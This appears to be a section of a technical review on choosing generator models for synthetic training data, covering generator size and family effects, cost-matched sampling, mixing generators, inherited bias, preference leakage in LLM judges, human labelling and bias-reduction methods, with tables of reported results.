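Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared twenty generators in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Nineteen were open models from six families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers had the open models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. GPT judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two collections of user requests. A trained model's score is the average percentage of comparisons it won, corrected for answer length on one collection.

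In five of the six open families, a smaller generator produced a better student than a larger one did. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat the 27-billion version for almost every base model, and the 70-billion Llama 3.1 beat the 405-billion version. Xu and colleagues call this the *larger models' paradox*. Smaller generators are not always better, though, since Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best overall.

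GPT-4 took part only in a smaller comparison, with a different set of 100,000 instructions and one base model, a 4-billion-parameter Llama:

| Generator | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.62 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 |

Family seems to matter more than size here, because a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat two Llama models ten times as large. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter answers, which the judges rated lower. If so, some of the ranking reflects the judges' preference for longer answers rather than what the students learned.

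Students also did relatively well with generators from their own family. Gemma-2-2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version. Such pairings also carry a risk of bias, because a shared base model is what lets hidden traits pass from generator to student.

### Predicting which generator will work

Training a student on every candidate's data is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that needs no training. Their explanation for the paradox is compatibility. A large model's answers may be good but too unlike anything the small student would write, much as a university textbook is of little use in a primary school. They combine quality and compatibility in the *compatibility-adjusted reward*:

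$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average score a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gives the generator's answers. *L* is the base model's average loss on those answers before any training, so it is high when the answers are unfamiliar. The researchers set β, which controls how much unfamiliarity counts, to 3.

Suppose one generator's answers have a reward of 14 and a loss of 0.8, and another's have a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.5. The first scores 14/3.4, or 4.1, and the second scores 12/2.5, or 4.8. The measure favours the second generator although its answers are worse in the reward model's view. (This only makes sense for positive rewards. Dividing a negative reward by a larger number would make unfamiliar answers look better.)

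To test the measure, Xu and colleagues ranked the generators by it and compared the ranking with the students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. With the best reward model alone, it was 0.871, so compatibility added very little on average. About 70% of the improvement came from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, where the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell slightly.

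So the measure is a reasonable way to shortlist generators, but it is weak evidence that compatibility explains the paradox. It also has no term for bias. A generator with the same stereotypes as the student model would, if anything, have a lower loss and a higher score.

### When better-looking solutions teach less

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested compatibility more directly by changing how solutions were written while keeping the problems fixed. Their main student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted 100,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and they kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then had GPT-5.2 edit those solutions or write new ones from scratch. The problems' original published solutions made up another dataset.

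They trained the student in two ways, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. For each dataset, the table shows the reward model's average score, the student's perplexity on the data before training, and the student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

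| Solutions written by | Reward | Perplexity | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| The original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| The student, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| The student | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7% | 37.1% |

With DFT, the order is exactly reversed, so higher reward goes with lower accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning the paradox is much less clear, and GPT-5.2's own solutions did slightly better than the student's. DFT by design favors text the student finds familiar. If it multiplies a token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token, a token at 5% counts for very little and one at 90% counts almost fully, so the student learns less from unfamiliar text. The result doesn't depend entirely on DFT, though, because a 7-billion-parameter student also did better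 with its own solutions under ordinary fine-tuning, by 31.5% to 29.2%.

One puzzle in the data asks for Anna's age, given that her friend Kati is in high school. The student tries 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn for Kati's age until Anna's comes out as a whole number. GPT-5.2's edited version replaces these attempts with one line of modular arithmetic, which is neater, but a small model may learn less from it.

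To test whether style was the problem, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct the student's reasoning again, this time imitating the student's way of writing. Accuracy with DFT rose from 34.1% to 38.2%, above the 37.1% from the student's unedited solutions. This is the study's best evidence on the effect of style, because only the editing instructions changed. Edits by Qwen2.5-Math-72B led to higher accuracy, 39.1%, but that model belongs to the student's family, so the gain could be due to family as well as style.

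Familiarity doesn't fully explain how much the student learned either. Its own solutions were more familiar to it than GPT-5.2's style-matched edits (perplexity of 1.52 versus 1.78), yet it learned more from the edits. Corrections help if their style isn't hard for the student to imitate.

Qian and colleagues use this to explain why others have found strong generators better. OpenMathInstruct-2, which presents a mathematics dataset, reported that data from a strong generator taught Llama-3.1-8B more than the same amount from a weaker one. The solutions had all been put into one concise format, and dense arithmetic had been cleaned up with fixed rules. That would have removed much of the difference in style, leaving the quality of the reasoning to decide the result. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Repeating the comparison without the shared format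 would test it.

### More samples for the same money

Comparing equal amounts of data also favours the large generator in a simpler way, because it ignores the cost. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, gave a small and a large generator the same computing budget instead. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* operations to write one token. If both models write solutions of about the same length, the numbers of solutions they can write for each problem are related by

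$$S_{\text{small}}=\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,S_{\text{large}}$$

Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters can therefore write three solutions for every one from the 27-billion version. The researchers compared 3 solutions with 1, and 30 with 10, keeping only those with the correct final answer. They measured three properties of the resulting data:

- *Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.
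- *Diversity* is the number of different correct solutions per problem.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of kept solutions that reach the correct answer by wrong reasoning.

The table shows how much higher each measure was for the 9B model than for the 27B model, on competition problems (MATH) and school problems (GSM-8K).

| Property | MATH | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 3 solutions against 1 | 11% | 8% |
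| Coverage, 30 against 10 | 6% | 1% |
| Diversity, 3 against 1 | 86% | 134% |
| Diversity, 30 against 10 | 125% | 158% |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 2% |

On MATH, the small model produced about 11 different correct solutions per problem in 30 attempts, which implies that the large model produced about 5 in its 10 attempts.

Students trained on the 9B model's data usually did better than those trained on the 27B model's data. Gemma-7B's accuracy on MATH was about 6% higher in relative terms at both budgets. Even the 27B model improved more when trained on the 9B model's solutions than on its own. When each generator wrote only one solution per problem, the 27B model's data gave better results, as in the studies that found strong generators better.

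Bansal and colleagues repeated this with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, using price as a stand-in for size. Pro cost 35 times as much per token as Flash, so they compared one solution per problem from Pro with 35 from Flash. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once, and Pro solved 61.1%. In relative terms, Gemma-7B's accuracy was 31.6% higher with Flash's data than with Pro's. It was still 19.1% higher with only five Flash solutions per problem, which cost about a seventh as much as one from Pro.

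### What the extra false positives mean

A check on final answers can't remove false positives, which are solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct answer. For example, in solving the puzzle about Anna and Kati, the student model makes an algebra mistake and gets Kati's age wrong, but still correctly gives Anna's age as 25. A student trained on many such solutions might learn to reach right answers by wrong methods.

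Bansal and colleagues tested whether students picked up faulty reasoning by having Gemini 1.5 Pro check the trained students' reasoning, averaging three rounds of checks. Students trained on the smaller generators' data had false-positive rates no worse than those trained on the larger generators' data. One likely reason is that many of the faults in the data were random, and students recover from random errors more easily than from systematic ones. But an overall rate can't show whether students copied a particular faulty method.

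The small generator's advantage also depends on having correct answers to check against. Without a filter, over 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong final answers, and the 27B model's data was slightly better for training than the smaller model's. Flash's data still beat Pro's, but for two of the three students, five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem worked better than 35. The researchers attributed this to the larger set containing more bad solutions.

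The small generator can also be the better choice for instructions such as "write a poem", which have no correct answer to filter by. With the same spending on answers to 5,000 general instructions, Gemma-9B followed instructions 12.8% more accurately, in relative terms, after training on answers from the smaller model, Flash, than after training on answers from Pro.

### When the generator only rephrases

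A generator needs less knowledge if it only rewrites text that already contains the facts. The evidence on this comes from pretraining data, not instruction data, and is limited to task scores. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, had Llama models of three sizes rephrase web pages, then trained new models on equal mixes of rephrased and ordinary web text. Average accuracy across 14 benchmarks was 45.5% with web text alone, 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rephraser, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Most of the gain from using a larger rephraser came between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

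Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found an even lower limit. They used models from Google's Gemma 3 family to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. The table gives the average benchmark score for students of four sizes.

| Generator size | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
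| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Every student model improved when the generator grew to 1 billion parameters, but scores showed no steady trend beyond that size. Changing the random seed moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so many of the remaining differences could be chance. The size at which larger generators stop helping depends on the task. With a more complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, a 4-billion-parameter model did better (14.58) than a 1-billion-parameter model (13.72).

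The two studies differ on whether the generator's family matters. DatologyAI compared four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from different developers, and the students trained on their data scored within one point of each other. OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest benchmark score of the four generators, produced the best data. Niklaus and colleagues compared six families at 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and found a spread of about two points, from 14.49 for Qwen3 to 16.55 for SmolLM2. Smaller generators may differ more in rewriting ability, and SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks.

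Niklaus and colleagues also point to *template collapse*, in which a generator produces almost the same structure every time. Of 10,000 texts by Qwen3, 7,619 began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's texts had 1,897 different openings. But Qwen3 followed the instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 texts, all of its outputs had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. A developer who checked only whether the output followed the prompt would therefore have picked the generator with the more repetitive data. Across the study, rigid formatting was weakly correlated with lower scores (−0.29).

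### One generator or several

If each generator has its own biases, mixing data from several should dilute them. Bansal and colleagues mixed 5 solutions per problem from the 27B model with 15 from the 9B model, using the same total compute as before. Two of the three students were less accurate when trained on the mixture than when trained on data from one generator. But both generators were Gemma models, and the researchers measured only accuracy.

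Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured all three outcomes. They had models of three sizes write new answers to the training questions in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. The small models had 7 to 10 billion parameters, the medium ones had 70 to 123 billion, and the large ones were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each size, they built one dataset entirely from a Llama model's answers and another in equal parts from the answers of four models, including that Llama. The student models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, both already instruction-tuned.

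The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones, averaging 243 tokens against 79, and their vocabulary grew more slowly. Schaffelder and Gatt describe the number of different words in a text of *n* tokens as

$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

where *K* and β are fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the one in the compatibility measure). For the human answers β was 0.62, so ten times as much text contains about 4.1 times as many different words. For the models β ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, which gives 3.4 to 3.8 times as many. Larger generators did no better than small ones on this.

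The next table shows the students' perplexity on unseen human answers, the share of harmful answers to *jailbreak* prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), and self-preference, where 0 means none.

| Student | Answers written by | Perplexity on human text | Harmful answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | (before training) | 8.33 | 38.0% | 0.258 |
| | One small model | 11.04 | 66.3% | 0.193 |
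| | Four small models | 6.88 | 59.4% | 0.159 |
| | People | 4.34 | 54.5% | −0.013 |
| 70B | (before training) | 5.94 | 14.1% | 0.238 |
| | One small model | 6.88 | 64.1% | 0.122 |
| | Four small models | 5.11 | 39.6% | 0.115 |
| | One medium model | 5.86 | 21.9% | 0.179 |
| | Four medium models | 4.42 | 28.8% | 0.126 |
| | One large model | 5.71 | 30.1% | 0.149 |
| | Four large models | 4.86 | 50.8% | 0.122 |
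| | People | 3.68 | 48.4% | 0.060 |

Students trained on four generators were always better at predicting human text than those trained on one. However, the single generator was always a Llama model, like the student, so the benefit could come from using more generators or from using generators less closely related to the student. A dataset written entirely by Qwen would help separate these effects. The results still contrast with those in mathematics, where Qian's student learned most from solutions close to its own. Here, the 8B student became worse at predicting human text after training on its own answers.

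The generator's size affected the variety of wording in the students' answers more than the number of generators did. On a scale where 100 means no repeated phrases, the 70B student's answers scored 73.8 after training on data from one small model and 77.5 after training on data from one large model. Using four generators instead of one added only 1.2 to 1.6 points. The students' answers hardly differed in variety of meaning.

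### Robustness

Using several generators did not reliably make the student models safer. Students trained on data from four small generators were safer than those trained on data from one, but with medium and large generators, the 70B student gave more harmful answers when its data came from four. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have firm but different rules about what to refuse, so mixing their data gives the student conflicting signals.

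The rise to 50.8% could also be due to particular models in the large group. GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 appear only in that group, and any one of them might account for the rise. Training on the mixture again with one generator left out each time would show whether one does. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the single medium generator did less damage than either the small or the large one. It was the 70B student itself, so its answers probably changed the student least. But the 8B student became much less safe even after training on its own answers.

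Training on human data was no safer. When the researchers asked harmful questions without a jailbreak, the 8B student gave harmful answers 47.2% of the time after training on human answers, and at most 3.9% after training on generated ones. The human-trained student's answers were often useless, though. Asked how to steal from an office, it listed 52 nearly identical tips. Its average quality score for these questions was 2.79 out of 5, compared with over 4.9 for the students trained on generated data. Students trained on generated answers were better at refusing plain harmful requests, but more capable when a jailbreak succeeded.

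### Preference for a model's own text

To measure self-preference, Schaffelder and Gatt used summaries of 100 news articles written by people and by four models, including an untuned Llama of the student's size. Each student saw every pair of summaries in both orders and chose the better one. Before training, the 8B student gave Llama's summaries an average preference of 0.80 and those of the other three models 0.57, 0.59 and 0.49. Its self-preference was about 0.25, the difference between 0.80 and the other three models' average of 0.55.

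All the training datasets reduced self-preference, and data from four generators reduced it more than data from one. The size of the generator made no consistent difference. For the 70B student, self-preference was 0.122, 0.179 and 0.149 with a single small, medium or large generator, respectively, and the differences between using four generators and one were as small as 0.007. With only 100 articles and one training run per dataset, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

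Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that human data eliminates self-preference, but the 8B student may instead have lost the ability to choose between two options. After training on human answers, it gave all five sources, including people, an average preference between 0.49 and 0.51, which is what a judge picking at random would give. It could still tell the summaries apart when the researchers asked it to rate them one at a time, giving the human ones 3.65 out of 5 on average and the models' about 4.1.

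## Tests and judges that share the generator's bias

Developers often test a student model with the same model that wrote its training data, or a closely related one. An error the student learned from that data can then raise its score, because the answer key contains the same error. Tests without an answer key have a similar problem, since models that act as judges tend to give higher ratings to text like their own.

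### When the generator labels the test

Suppose a generator labels posts as offensive or not, and consistently mislabels certain kinds of post that make up 20% of the total. A student that copies it exactly scores 100% on a test that the generator labelled and 80% on one with correct labels. The table adds two students that have unlearned some or all of the errors.

| Student | Generator's labels | Correct labels |
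|---|---|---|
| Copies every error | 100% | 80% |
| Corrects half of the errors | 90% | 90% |
| Corrects every error | 80% | 100% |

The generator's labels rank the three students in exactly the wrong order. A developer who relied on this test would reject any training method that removed the bias, and a larger test would give the same ranking.

Using a different model to label the test helps only if that model makes different errors. Suppose the generator and a second model each mislabel 20% of posts, independently of each other. When the second model labels the test, a student that copies the generator exactly scores 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and a fully correct student scores 80%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right. If the two models share three-quarters of their errors, the copy scores 90% and the correct student still scores 80%. The copy scores higher than the correct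 student whenever the models share more than half of their errors.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this inflation in seven models that wrote and labelled their own test sets. They divided each model's score by the average of all seven and compared this ratio with the one from a human-made test. When a model wrote and labelled its own test, its ratio rose by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When it only labelled questions written by people, the ratio still rose by 0.092 and 0.055. So most of the inflation came from models repeating their own wrong answers, and much less from their choice of topics or wording.

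A model can do better on a test it wrote even when it doesn't score the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba and three other languages. Each model then translated all the texts into English, and a separate metric scored the translations. Each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. These figures use the other models' rankings as the ground truth, so they measure only relative favouritism.

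### Preference leakage

For open-ended answers, developers often have a judge model read two answers and pick the better one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that are related to the model that generated a student's training data. *Preference leakage* is the resulting inflation of the student's score. The judge and the generator can be related in three ways:

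- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They compared the trained models in pairs on two sets of user questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), with the generators as judges.

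Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of generator *i*, when it competes against the student of generator *j*. The *preference leakage score* is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

For example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score is roughly the difference in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

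The table gives scores averaged over the two question sets, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators that also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

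The size of the effect depends heavily on which models a developer uses. It is large in four pairs and close to zero in two, both of which include Llama. The three pairs with the highest scores all include Gemini. In a check on 100 AlpacaEval questions, three human annotators' choices also suggested that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

To compare the kinds of relatedness, the researchers used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

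| Relation between judge and generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance runs, the trained Mistral students wrote answers for a second generation of Mistral students, which GPT-4o and Gemini then judged. The bias was almost unchanged after this extra step. For the last two rows, the same-series judges were GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the older judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

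The score also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the students first trained on human-written answers and the generators only chose between pairs of answers. In mixed datasets, the score rose with the share of generated answers, and no share was clearly safe.

Part of the preference seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing format instead lowered it to 9.8%, and removing wording lowered it to 11.2%. However, any rewriting by a single model may make answers more alike, and the experiment has no neutral rewrite for comparison.

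### Weak points of the score

The score compares the judges with each other, without a human reference. If people would call two students equal and both judges give the same student 60%, the score is zero even though both judges are biased. A near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama therefore doesn't prove that either judge is fair, and a high score doesn't show which judge is wrong.

Noisy judging also lowers the score, because a judge that picks at random gives every student 50%. The older judges may have scored 2.8% partly because they were worse at judging. The comparison by relatedness uses only one student model and the pair of generators with the strongest effect. Rewording the judges' prompt moved that pair's Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%, so the exact percentages mean little outside this set-up.

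The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. But the two leaderboards use different questions, and a shift of about one place among some 40 models could have many causes.

### Later tests, for and against

A larger study in September 2026 found evidence of bias in the weakest of the three relations, where the judge and the generator belong to the same model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge one another's answers in every combination, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each family's judge supported its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did.

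Measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family requires comparing different judges on the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which is close to neutral, while the other judges gave them only 42.1%. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for other families would hide this bias, because Yi's answers were weaker. The same comparison would make Qwen look twice as biased as it is. The preference leakage score avoids this problem because it also compares two judges on the same student model.

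Awuni and his co-workers then added human verdicts on 248 pairs of answers to their statistical model, and the family effect did not shrink. It shrank by 61% when they added how predictable each answer was to the judge. This fits the idea that judges reward familiar text, though the researchers don't treat it as proof of the cause. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports evidence against a simple version of that idea. Post-training made models' stories more predictable to judges of the same family but barely increased those judges' preference for predictable stories.

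*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference. After subtracting human scores for the same answers, it estimated effects between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations for three model families. Neither this study nor *Who Judges Matters* trained student models on a judge's data, so their results are more relevant to family preference in general than to leakage through training.

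In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues trained two small student models on 1,000 to 3,800 examples of dental hygiene coaching from Claude Sonnet 5, and found no consistent leakage. If a Claude judge favoured such students, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the training set grew. They clearly rose in three of 14 comparisons and clearly fell in six. This is a weak test, because the first 1,000 examples may already have taught the students Claude's style. The study also had no students trained on another generator's data for comparison, and no expert had graded the answers.

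### Labels from people

The most direct way to expose a shared error is to have people label a random sample of the test. The sample must include items on which the student and the generator agree. In the worked example they agree on everything, so a developer who sent only disagreements to human reviewers would send none. Reviewers who checked 100 random items should find about 20 errors.

Reviewers shouldn't see a model's answer before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from crowdworkers who worked without help, and scored significantly higher against labels from workers who had seen model suggestions.

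Human labels also contain mistakes, such as the dialect bias in hate speech data, and a single label can't reflect reasonable disagreement. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) corrected labels in existing test sets with help from experts, which raised the measured performance of nine models and changed their ranking.

### Judges from unrelated families

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that add structured information to articles, shows how to choose a panel of judges. It used three models, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and excluded any from the same family as the generator or the student. It hid from the judges which model had produced each output, and had them grade against the full article rather than the generator's answer. The study accepted a finding only if it held for each judge separately.

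Such a panel removes family preference but not the errors that most models share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ̄, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

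All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair in the whole set. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the judges may do better on clearer questions. Still, about half of the errors that all nine made were false contradictions, which is a shared systematic bias.

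Unrelated models are also hard to identify because developers often don't disclose which models' outputs they trained on. The inheritance runs suggest that such training can pass a preference from one model to another.

### Results by subgroup and domain

Lu and Smith's experiments showed that an overall score can hide errors on rare classes. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models label Bengali social media comments. Judged against a reference based on human labels, the models missed 79% of hateful comments. Hateful comments made up only 9.2% of the total, so a model that missed this share of them but made no other errors would still be about 93% accurate. The instruction to answer "no" when unsure contributed to the misses. Reporting results for each class separately would reveal the problem.

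Breaking down test scores by subgroup reveals the generator's bias only if the test labels are independent of the generator. Suppose all the errors in the worked example fall on posts in one dialect, which make up a quarter of the total. The student scores 20% on that dialect and 100% on everything else when tested against correct labels, but 100% on both when tested against the generator's labels.

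The developer must also know which groups to check and have enough labels for each. If a group writes 5% of posts, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of its posts. Even with 50 posts from the group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Sampling more posts from small groups helps, but checking 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm on average.

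Developers should preferably test a student in a new domain on human-written text rather than another model's dataset, because shortcuts carry over between machine-written datasets. A lower score on human-written text in the new domain may only mean that the domain is harder. To check, the developer can train a second student on human labels for the original texts and test both students in the new domain. If the student trained on the generated labels loses much more accuracy, those labels are a likely cause.

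## Ways to reduce inherited bias

A developer can try to reduce bias before any data is generated by varying the prompts. For example, adding attributes to prompts spread ChatGPT's news articles across six continents. Developers can also intervene when choosing which generated answers to keep, collecting labels, mixing in human data, or training the student model. Deleting the examples that show a bias often fails because the remaining examples can carry it too. Most alternatives to deletion require the developer to already be able to name or measure the bias.

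### Choosing which answers to keep

Shimabucoro and colleagues, who studied what students pick up by accident, also tried to steer it. In *active inheritance*, one or more generators write several answers to each prompt, and the student trains only on the answer with the most of some wanted property. If *Y* is the set of answers to prompt *x* and *f* is a function that scores them, the student trains on

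$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in Y} f(x,y)$$

To reduce an unwanted property such as toxicity, the developer keeps the answer with the lowest score. Any score that a program can compute from the text works, and the developer doesn't need access to the generator's internals.

The researchers chose either from ten answers by LLaMa2-7B or from the answers of five different models. As a control, they trained students on random answers from the same pools. Each cell shows the student's score before training, after training on random answers, and after training on chosen ones. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, and toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation of each prompt, averaged across prompts.

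| Pool | Student | Length (tokens) | Lexical diversity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | LLaMa2-7B | 196 / 184 / 211 | 56.4 / 63.1 / 72.9 | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 |
| One model | Mixtral | 148 / 290 / 313 | 55.5 / 67.7 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 |
| Five models | LLaMa2-7B | 196 / 344 / 326 | 56.4 / 53.8 / 60.9 | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 |
| Five models | Mixtral | 148 / 303 / 321 | 55.5 / 55.9 / 64.2 | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 |

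Most of the gain in length did not come from selection. Training Mixtral on selected answers from one model lengthened its own answers by 165 tokens, but training it on random answers added 142. In one case, a student trained on random answers wrote longer answers than one trained on selected answers. The results are much stronger for the other two measures, with selection raising lexical diversity by 7 to 12 points and cutting toxicity by 17 to 30 compared with random answers.

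The toxicity test used prompts from the same collection as the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the improvement extends to other prompts. A model can also get a low toxicity score by refusing to respond. In one of the published examples, the retrained model declines to continue a political rant.

Selection can only work if at least one candidate has the desired property. If a generator uses a stock phrase in 80% of its answers, every answer in a pool of ten candidates will contain the phrase for about 11% of prompts. If it uses the phrase in 99% of its answers, this will happen for about 90% of prompts. When Shimabucoro and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 25 candidates per prompt, larger pools helped with lexical diversity but not with length.

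Social bias is harder to select against. A score like BBQ's comes from a whole set of questions, so it can't rank two answers to an ordinary prompt. Many stereotypes also show up only across many answers. A dataset in which every nurse is a woman is skewed, even if each biography in it is unobjectionable. Selecting for one property may also change others, which the researchers did not monitor.

### Asking the generator for several labels

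A language model that must give one label has to guess when it is unsure. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask it for every label that might fit and have a small student model choose among them. On TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, GPT-3.5's single labels were right for 71.1% of the training questions. When it listed every label that might fit, the lists averaged 1.7 labels and included the right one for 89.1% of the questions.

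The student, RoBERTa, starts by giving equal weight to each label on a text's list. It then adjusts the weights to match its own predictions. If *s* is the list and *p*ⱼ is the student's current probability for label *j*, the new training target for each label on the list is

$$q_j=\frac{p_j}{\sum_{k\in s}p_k}$$

Suppose the list is "entity" and "location", and the student gives these labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, with 0.2 left for other labels. The new targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The method relies on the student learning consistent patterns before it memorises individual errors. It also sets aside texts for which the student's top label is not on the list, until the student becomes very confident about them.

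The table gives accuracy on human-labelled test sets. FreeAL is the strongest single-label method in most of these tests, and it uses some of the same extra training techniques.

| Task | Single labels (FreeAL) | Lists of labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| Medical conditions | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 97.9% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
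| News topics | 88.6% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Parts of medical abstracts | 68.3% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| Banking requests | 74.6% | 76.0% | 93.3% |

Lists helped on every task, but usually by only a point or two. On three tasks, the student model still scored at least ten points below one trained on human labels. A better generator narrows that gap. With lists from GPT-4o, accuracy on TREC rose to 96.4%.

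Xia and colleagues also prove a condition under which the student recovers every true label. Let *R*(*c*, *c*′) be the share of texts from class *c* that carry the wrong label *c*′ in the data behind the generator's predictions. If the student learns from the generator's two most likely labels, the condition is

$$R_{c,c'}+\sum_{i\neq c}R_{c,i}<1\quad\text{for every } c \text{ and every } c'\neq c$$

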